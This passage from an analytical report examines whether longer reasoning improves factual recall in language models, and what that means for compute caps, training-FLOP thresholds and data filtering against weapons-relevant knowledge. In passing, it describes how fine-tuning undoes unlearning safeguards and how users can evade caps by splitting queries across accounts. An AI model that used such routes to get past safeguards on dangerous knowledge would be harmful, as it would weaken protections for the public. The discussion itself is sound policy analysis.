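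Zhang and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model had its largest relative gains on SimpleQA questions that take three or more steps through the knowledge graph. However, their step counts are rough because they assumed that any question without a listed relation needed more than three steps. The hardest group may therefore include simple questions that the graph did not cover.

### Medical examinations

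Medical questions test both knowledge and inference. A doctor has to know which drugs interact and work out what a patient's symptoms have in common. In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on medical questions with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then varied how long the models reasoned. The table shows their average accuracy over ten sets of medical questions.

| Model size | Answering directly (%) | Told to think step by step (%) | Trained on 1,000 solutions (%) | Trained on 23,000 solutions (%) |
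|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.3 | 53.4 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| 32 billion parameters | 60.7 | 61.0 | 68.2 | – |

The trained models improved as their thinking budgets grew, and the gains began to level off at about 4,000 tokens. Forcing them to continue by inserting "Wait" brought little further improvement and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

The plateau comes roughly ten times later than on SimpleQA, probably in part because the medical questions need more inference. The multiple-choice format of most medical tests may also matter. Choosing among four options takes at most two bits of information, whereas producing one of 1,024 possible answers takes ten. A model that has stored a fact too weakly to produce it may still recognise it, and can use what it knows about the other options to rule them out.

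Huang and colleagues attribute the plateau to missing medical knowledge. One of their questions depends on the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7B model trained on 1,000 solutions lacked this fact, reasoned for longer than the other two models and answered incorrectly. The 7B model trained on 23,000 solutions and the 32B model had both learned it and answered correctly after a short trace. Another question was about which artery had stopped a girl's kidneys, fused at their lower ends, from rising to their normal position. The model correctly named the inferior mesenteric artery, but when forced to continue, it produced a false claim and changed its answer.

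These examples suggest that missing knowledge is a plausible cause, but they don't show how common it is. The larger model also reasons better, and models learn more than facts from additional training examples. A more direct test would have been to give the weakest model the fact about the artery and ask the question again.

Later studies mostly agree that gains slow down, but they disagree about where. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on 15 sets of 200 medical questions, with budgets from zero to unlimited. Most models improved quickly up to 256 tokens and slowly after 512. Reasoning raised accuracy by 15% to 20% for the smaller models and 5% to 10% for the larger ones. They also fitted a logarithmic formula to the results, but its coefficient of 0.08 cannot be right. It implies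 a gain of 0.08 × ln 1,025, or about 55 percentage points, between no reasoning and 1,024 tokens, which is several times what they measured. For the DeepSeek models, they imposed each budget by cutting off a complete trace, so part of the early gain comes from letting the model finish.

*MedFact* (2025) tested the "Wait" method on the 32B model from Huang and colleagues by having it check Chinese medical texts for errors. The method did not improve performance, and the longer traces led the model to report errors that were not there.

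Newer commercial models differ in how much they gain from reasoning. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy on medical questions rose from 74.9% without reasoning to 81.3% at medium effort, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 83.1% at low effort to 83.5% at high. This fits the pattern that turning reasoning on helps and extending it adds little, although neither model went through both comparisons. When misleading statements were inserted into the questions, more reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly less likely to accept them and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly more likely.

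The evidence on what causes models' medical errors is mixed. In *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026), errors of knowledge made up most of the failures in every variant of the medical model under study. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) found more reasoning errors than knowledge errors for GPT-5, on cases that require reading several medical images. A language model acting as judge found 917 faulty steps in the cases GPT-5 got wrong, and labelled 45% of them as reasoning errors and 30% as errors of medical knowledge, with some steps possibly having both labels. The two studies used different tasks, but they also tested different models, and GPT-5 probably has fewer gaps in its medical knowledge. It scored 95.8% on MedQA, a question set based on the US medical licensing exam, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). The 32B model from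 Huang and colleagues scored 83.5%. Missing knowledge therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle for small models than for the strongest ones, and it may limit one model's score on a medical exam but not another's.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Putting the facts in the prompt removes the need to recall them. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about the opening section of each of 100 Wikipedia articles. Some ask for a fact in the text, some require arithmetic or reasoning about dates, and some have no answer in the text. The team then replaced the people, places, numbers and dates with invented ones, without changing the structure of the texts or questions. A model can't have stored the invented facts, so it has to take them from the document. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b answered correctly.

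| Effort | Real facts (%) | Invented facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 |

The same model gets about 4% of SimpleQA questions right. The MemoReason questions are easier in other ways, but having the text available surely accounts for much of the difference. Medium effort helped in both versions, and high effort then lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points. That drop is small but statistically significant, so more reasoning can reduce accuracy even when a model has all the facts it needs.

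Tighidet and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo-3 7B, one trained to write out its reasoning and one not. The reasoning version did 15.0 points better on questions that require inference about real facts and 12.6 points better when the facts were invented. The two versions have different weights, so some of this gain may come from other differences in their training. But better recall can hardly explain the gain on invented facts.

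### Searching for a missing fact

When neither the weights nor the prompt contains a fact, a search tool may supply it. This changes the information-theoretic limit, which for a closed model depends only on what its weights contain. Zhao and colleagues call the outside source *O* and replace the earlier chain of steps with

*A* → (*p̂*, *O*) → *T* → *R̂*,

where *A* is the true answer, *p̂* the trained model, *T* the transcript and *R̂* the output. The same inequality then gives

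*I*(*A*; *R̂* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; (*p̂*, *O*) | *c*) = *I*(*A*; *p̂* | *c*) + *I*(*A*; *O* | *p̂*, *c*).

The equality is a standard rule for splitting information into parts. Its last term is the information the source adds to what the weights already contain. Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, so that identifying the right one takes 10 bits, and the weights hold 3 bits about it. The model must then be wrong at least 60% of the time. If a document in the source states the answer, the last term is 7 bits, which brings the total to 10 and the minimum error rate to zero.

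More computation can help when a model has access to search. The model has to find a document and bring its text into the transcript before using it. Each further query can bring in a page the model has not seen, and further reasoning can help it decide what to look for next. Without search, additional tokens draw on the same weights as the earlier ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given that a 2023 article analyses the film's allegorical theme and that the article's author shares a name with a winner of the AIA Henry Adams Medal. Few models are likely to have stored this chain of facts, but a patient person with a search engine could follow it.

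On BrowseComp-Plus, with a search tool, more computation raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. Its answer rate rose only from 58% to 61%, but the share of its attempts that were right rose from 71% to 87%. Without the tool, longer reasoning made the model answer more often and less reliably, as it usually does for OpenAI's models on closed-book questions. Nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination ratio by more than ten points.

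The contrast is striking, but it comes from one model and one set of questions. A higher setting may make a model search more often as well as think longer, and the accuracy figures do not separate the two effects.

### Agents that answer without reading

A search tool helps only if the model uses what it finds. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, gave models one tool that returned short extracts from five passages and another that opened a passage in full. The questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from Wikipedia. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 questions from each set, with thinking budgets of zero and 1,024 tokens, and counted how often it answered without opening a passage.

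| Question set | Change in answers given without reading (percentage points) | Net change in correct answers (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +5.7 | −44 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +24.8 | −67 |
| MuSiQue | +42.6 | −73 |

With thinking on, the model skipped the reading more often and got fewer questions right on all three sets. One possible reason, which Roh and Han did not test, is that a model can fill its trace with half-remembered facts and plausible guesses and use them in place of evidence, much as gpt-oss-20b did when it "recalled" a list of AAAI Fellows.

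More reasoning helped GPT-5 mini but hurt the other model. Raising GPT-5 mini's effort from minimal to medium made it much less likely to answer with too little evidence, and its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.8% on HotpotQA, from 64.4% to 88.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 34.2% to 67.1% on MuSiQue. These are among the largest gains from extra reasoning on any factual task in this field, and they depend on documents that the model could open. Minimal effort produces little or no reasoning, so for both models this is close to a comparison between reasoning and no reasoning.

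Roh and Han recovered some of the lost accuracy with little extra computation by adding a simple rule. If the model answered before opening a passage, the system rejected the answer and told it to read one first. For GPT-5 mini at minimal effort, the rule raised accuracy by 3.2 points on HotpotQA, 5.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 9.4 on MuSiQue. At medium effort, in a smaller test with 100 questions from each set, it did not help on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 on MuSiQue. The model already read enough at medium effort, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA the extra steps often used up its allowance before it could answer.

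### A test for a knowledge-bound task

A task is knowledge-bound if missing or unretrieved facts, and not faulty inference, cause most of a model's failures on it. The name of a benchmark does not settle this, as the medical results show, but a small experiment can. It runs the same model on the same sample of questions in three ways:

1. closed-book, at the model's usual reasoning length;
2. closed-book, with a trace several times as long;
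3. at the usual length, with the relevant facts in the prompt but without the conclusion that the model has to draw from them.

If *a* is the accuracy in the first run and *b* the accuracy in the third, the facts fixed a net share of (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the failures. A share above one half means the task is knowledge-bound for that model. Replacing *b* with the accuracy in the second run gives the net share that longer reasoning fixed. The table applies the formula to two invented tasks.

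| | Obscure biographical questions | Scheduling puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, usual length | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy, longer trace | 43% | 70% |
| Accuracy, facts supplied | 85% | 46% |
| Failures repaired by longer reasoning | 5% | 50% |
| Failures repaired by the facts | 75% | 10% |

The biographical questions are knowledge-bound, unlike the puzzles. Questions that ask for a single fact, as nearly all of SimpleQA's do, are knowledge-bound from the start. The third run is pointless for them because the relevant fact is the answer.

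Supplying facts in the prompt can exaggerate the role of knowledge, because it also reveals which facts matter. For example, mentioning the internal carotid system in a question about a nosebleed gives away part of the diagnosis. Adding some true but irrelevant facts reduces this problem. Another check is to ask for each fact separately. If a model correctly answers when Diana was born and who was prime minister in 1968 but gets the combined question wrong, it has failed at inference.

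The supplied facts also have to be usable. *MedCoG* (2026) ran a similar experiment on hard MedQA questions, using a system that chose between plain reasoning and reasoning with added knowledge. Plain reasoning would have been enough for 33 questions, and added knowledge would have helped with only 13. No strategy solved another 33. This suggests that most of the questions the system could solve were not limited by missing knowledge. But the added knowledge included paths from a knowledge graph that were noisy and hard for the model to interpret, so some of the unsolved questions may have needed a fact that the system supplied badly or not at all.

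If a task turns out to be knowledge-bound, the model may have failed to store the facts or only to retrieve them. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test, which gives the model the text leading up to a fact, can help show which, as can a fourth run with reasoning off. If accuracy is much lower without reasoning, as it was for GPT-5 on SimpleQA, the model has stored facts that it needs a short trace to retrieve. If accuracy is equally low with and without reasoning, as it was for the two Qwen3 models, the facts are probably missing, and a search tool or a larger model is more likely to help than a longer trace.

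## What a cap on computation leaves in place

A compute cap would restrict long mathematical reasoning directly, but the evidence on recall suggests that a model would keep most of its knowledge of facts. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The facts that a knowledge-bound task requires are in the model's weights.
2. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use.
3. Recalling a fact from the weights takes little computation.
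4. A compute cap therefore leaves performance on knowledge-bound tasks almost unchanged.

The conclusion follows only if "little computation" means less than the cap allows. Most of the doubt concerns this condition, but the claims about the weights also have exceptions.

### Missing facts and changing weights

Whether a model has stored a fact depends on the model and on how obscure the fact is. The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile, while small models seem to have stored very few of those in SimpleQA. Missing facts do not weaken the argument on closed-book questions, because the model could not have recalled them without a cap either. They do matter when the model can search, because success then depends on how many pages it can find and read, and some caps limit that.

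A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but anyone who has a copy can change them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new text. A cap on the computation per answer would not prevent this. To test safeguards, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors.

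### How low a cap can go before recall suffers

For most of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, accuracy on factual questions levelled off after a few hundred reasoning tokens. A cap somewhat above that length should therefore reduce recall only slightly. It would also mainly affect questions that the model was going to get wrong anyway, since Ma and Hewitt found that gpt-oss-20b wrote longer traces when it failed.

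The cap needs to be higher than the published trace lengths, because those are averages. If a model writes 300 tokens on nine questions and 2,000 on a tenth, the average is 470, but a cap of 470 would cut off the longest trace less than a quarter of the way through. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 192 tokens on average with a budget of 256, yet it improved on SimpleQA when the budget grew to 1,024. Some newer models may need a higher cap, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview's gain at high effort suggests.

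A cap that removes reasoning altogether reduces recall much more. Calderon and colleagues estimate that frontier models need reasoning to recall 10% to 20% of the WikiProfile facts. The table, calculated from their results, compares the facts each model knew with and without reasoning.

| Model | Known with reasoning available (%) | Known without reasoning (%) | Share of known facts lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
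| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.4 | 72.2 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | 61.6 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.5 | 56.6 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.0 | 43.5 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.7 | 45.0 | 30 |

The losses are slightly overstated because the first column includes a few facts that the models knew only without reasoning. They also depend on WikiProfile's strict test of what a model knows. Still, banning reasoning would remove between a seventh and a third of what these models know about well-documented subjects. On SimpleQA, which tests more obscure facts, GPT-5 lost half its correct answers without reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost only about a tenth.

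A cap would also have to cover the visible answer. If it counted only hidden reasoning tokens, users could ask the model to reason in its reply, as Calderon and colleagues did with GPT-4.1.

### Caps on an answer, on samples and on a task

Zhao and colleagues tested longer traces, repeated sampling and search separately, so their results help to predict what different caps would do.

| What the cap limits | Likely effect on closed-book recall | Effect on search |
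|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens per answer | Small above roughly 1,000 tokens, often large at zero | Small if the model can make many calls |
| Number of sampled answers | Up to about four points of accuracy, but more wrong answers | None within a single answer |
| Total computation per task | Small, unless the cap is very low | Large |

A cap per answer does little to limit an agent, a system that calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools. An agent that makes 30 calls and writes 500 reasoning tokens in each would never reach a cap of 1,000 tokens per answer, but a cap of 5,000 tokens per task would stop it after ten calls. A single factual question that takes 500 tokens would fit under both caps.

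The effect of a cap also depends on whether it counts the text that the model reads. If each of 30 searches returns 2,000 tokens, and the model rereads all the results so far after each one, it reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or 930,000 tokens, while writing only 15,000. Providers can avoid some of this work by storing intermediate results. A cap on total computation would count this reading, but a cap on tokens written would miss nearly all of it.

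A cap on computation per task could therefore limit factual work that relies on search. More computation made GPT-5 mini more accurate on BrowseComp-Plus only when it had a search tool. But the cap would have little effect if the user had already found the right document and pasted it into the prompt.

Users could also get around a cap on samples or tasks by splitting their requests. Someone who wants 15 samples can ask the same question 15 times, perhaps from different accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models after training, lists such distributed queries among the threats that users pose. To enforce the cap, a provider would have to link the requests, which means monitoring what people ask.

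### A cap that fits one model may not fit the next

If developers trained a model to recall more facts directly, it would need fewer reasoning tokens, and a cap chosen for its predecessor would restrict it less. This is an inference, but it has some support. Calderon and colleagues suggest that developers could improve direct recall by adding self-generated questions and answers to the training text, or through training after the main run. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to improve gpt-oss-20b's recall while barely lengthening its reasoning traces.

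*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a more general route. A developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to produce the same final answers without the reasoning, and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned in a similar way. Its final network reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. Ord says it is unclear whether this would work for language models.

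A model trained only on its predecessor's output cannot gain information about an arbitrary fact that the predecessor lacked, so for facts, such training can only make stored knowledge easier to reach. There is still room for improvement, because GPT-5 could recall more than a fifth of the WikiProfile facts only by reasoning.

Results so far are mixed on whether newer models recall more without reasoning. On AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's score without reasoning barely rose, from 28.1% for GPT-5 to 29.3% for GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 recalled fewer WikiProfile facts directly than GPT-5. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's score without reasoning on AA-Omniscience rose from 40.7% to 45.2%, while the gain from reasoning shrank from 5.0 points to 1.2. A regulator who wanted a cap to keep the same effect would need to retest it on each new model.

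### Effects on wrong answers

A moderate cap could make a model more reliable. GPT-5's ratio of right to wrong answers on SimpleQA was about 0.8 without reasoning, 2.8 at low effort and 1.8 at high effort. Capping GPT-5 at low effort would avoid most of the extra wrong answers it gives at high effort.

Removing reasoning has less predictable effects. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B gave at least twice as many wrong answers without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave fewer.

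The type of cap also matters, because an effort setting leads a model to finish a shorter trace, while a hard limit can stop the trace at any point. A hard limit can therefore cut off useful checking, especially on questions that combine several facts. The model may then abstain or give a wrong answer that more tokens would have corrected, as happened with the Gemini 2.5 models at small budgets. A cap on samples would also rule out majority voting, which reduced wrong answers in every model that Zhao and colleagues tried it on.

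People who cannot check a model's answers benefit when it makes fewer confident mistakes, which complicates the use of caps against misuse. If a cap left GPT-5's recall intact and removed its worst guesses, the model would be a more reliable reference for everyone, including people looking for dangerous information.

### Knowledge tests in safety evaluations

The most relevant test would run the same model at several effort levels on questions about dangerous subjects. Developers already publish overall scores on such questions. xAI, for example, uses WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory troubleshooting. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers reported in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026).

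| Test | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Grok 4.5, high effort | Human baseline, from the Grok 4.1 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 87 | 90.9 | 61 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 84 | 87.3 | 43 |
| VCT | 61 | 65.5 | 22 |

The Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.5 model cards can't show what a cap would do. xAI released one version of Grok 4.1 that reasons and one that answers directly. It tested both for refusals, dishonesty and flattery, but ran the dangerous-knowledge tests only on the version that reasons. For Grok 4.5, it gives dangerous-knowledge scores only at high effort. Running the tests with reasoning off would have shown how much the scores depend on it, though testing the strongest setting makes sense for measuring the most a model can do. The two models' scores are also not directly comparable, because xAI removed the safeguards for the Grok 4.1 tests and left them on for Grok 4.5's WMDP scores.

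On medical questions, GPT-5.4 scored about six points lower without reasoning than at medium effort. If Grok 4.5 lost as much on WMDP biology, its score would be around 85%, still well above the human baseline. This is only a rough guess, since the models and subjects differ.

Multiple-choice scores also overstate what a model can recall unaided. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reasoning may make a model better at spotting such clues, so even a comparison across effort levels would measure more than recall.

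A cap on computation can still help against misuse of a model that scores high on knowledge tests, because a dangerous project also requires planning and problem-solving. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.1 beat the human baselines on WMDP and VCT but fell below them on tests that involve reading scientific figures (34% against 77%) and planning genetic cloning (46% against 60%). A cap seems more likely to lower performance on tasks like these than on factual recall.

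### Limits that act on knowledge itself

Model size limits how many facts a model can store, as the results for Gemma 3 and Li's comparison of open-weight models showed. The limit also seems to last, because Li found no clear improvement in recall among models of the same size. But limiting size reduces a model's knowledge of everything, including medicine and history.

Developers can target particular knowledge by removing it from the training text. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology that could be relevant to weapons, using a two-stage filter. The first stage flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, could then review the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The keyword stage flagged fewer than 10% of documents, and the review used less than 1% as much computation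 as training.

The researchers trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. One version of the filter discarded every document that matched the keywords, without review, which removed about 8% of the main training text. Because the WMDP questions are easy to game, the researchers used two stricter subsets. In the harder one, the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability after adjusting for length. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

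Filtering was also harder to undo than earlier safeguards for models with public weights, which typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on biology text, more than ten times as many as the best earlier methods. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, and note that the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce.

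The weakness of filtering is that a model can still use facts it never learned if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A filtered model therefore depends on search or on documents that the user supplies for the missing facts. A cap on total computation could restrict the search, but reading one abstract takes very little computation. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the document may not need the model. They add that a company could use the models' ability to work from supplied documents to give trusted users access to a specialised library.

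Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training, usually by adjusting the weights. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts the network's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and stopped models from using the supplied abstracts. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no biology focus quickly undid it, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, although no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

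The difference between filtering training data and unlearning resembles Calderon and colleagues' distinction between encoding and recall. Filtering prevents the model from encoding a fact, whereas unlearning often seems to leave the fact in place and block access to it. Since reasoning helps models recall facts they have encoded, it might also recover some that unlearning has suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues could not test this because their models had no training in reasoning or even in following instructions. The models were also small and weak by current standards, so filtering may work differently in larger models that can infer more from the biology left in the training data.

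### Rules on training and inference compute

Existing rules count the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer has extra obligations. In the United States, a now-revoked executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari notes that neither rule counts inference, the computation a model uses when it answers.

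Ord argues that longer reasoning could break this approach. His rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, is

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds, and then gives it 10,000 times as much inference. The rule yields 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model might perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord adds that inference helps some tasks far more than others, and that current methods stop improving beyond some point. He suggests that the biggest gains come on tasks where people have to reason methodically or spend a long time, and remembering a person's birthday is not such a task.

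For factual recall, the figure of 0.7 should fall close to zero once a model has a few hundred reasoning tokens. Reasoning for longer would then add little to what the model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP had learned in training. Ord notes that developers who want to use training computation efficiently increase the model's size and its training data by equal factors, so a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation would be about 32 times larger. That is about 1.5 tenfold increases in size. Li estimates that each tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points on his factual questions, so the larger model would score about 24 points higher. Extra inference might close the gap with the larger model in mathematics but not in knowledge. The 24-point estimate is rough, partly because many developers now train smaller models on more data to make them cheaper to run.

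Longer reasoning adds little to factual recall, which suggests that thresholds on training computation are a better guide to a model's knowledge than to its reasoning ability. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that inference lets smaller models match larger ones, which undermines rules that apply to the model alone. This objection is serious when the risk comes from reasoning or from agents that try many approaches, as in searching software for security flaws. It is much weaker when the risk comes from facts, because a small model cannot reason its way to facts it never stored. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. A combined measure would overrate a small model's knowledge if it gave inference the same weight for every task.

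Writers who defend thresholds mostly accept that thresholds are not enough on their own. According to Ansari, Pistillo and colleagues favour using them alongside tests of what models can do and monitoring after release, while Erben and colleagues defend the EU's threshold in detail but treat inference as an open problem. Hooker argues that training computation has no stable relationship with risk. Ansari thinks thresholds are a useful first screen but cannot govern what happens after training.

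Adding inference to the rules would be difficult. Ord points out that the thresholds identify dangerous models, while a limit on inference would depend on how someone uses a model. He suggests covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, plus smaller ones, perhaps above 10²⁴, whose further training lets them benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complex and less clear-cut. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that monitoring systems can currently tell training from inference by their patterns of computation, but that the two may become harder to distinguish.

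Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference and found that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five. The ratings also assume that the company cooperates. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a state determined to evade the rules, and the ratings do not cover models people run on their own computers.

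The difference between knowledge and reasoning matters most for open-weight models. Recall takes so little computation that anyone who can run such a model can get most of its factual knowledge, and no provider can cap their use. Ord expects stolen or freely available weights to be less valuable if the best performance requires huge amounts of inference, because whoever has them must still pay for the computation. That may be right for mathematics and code, but it applies much less to factual recall.
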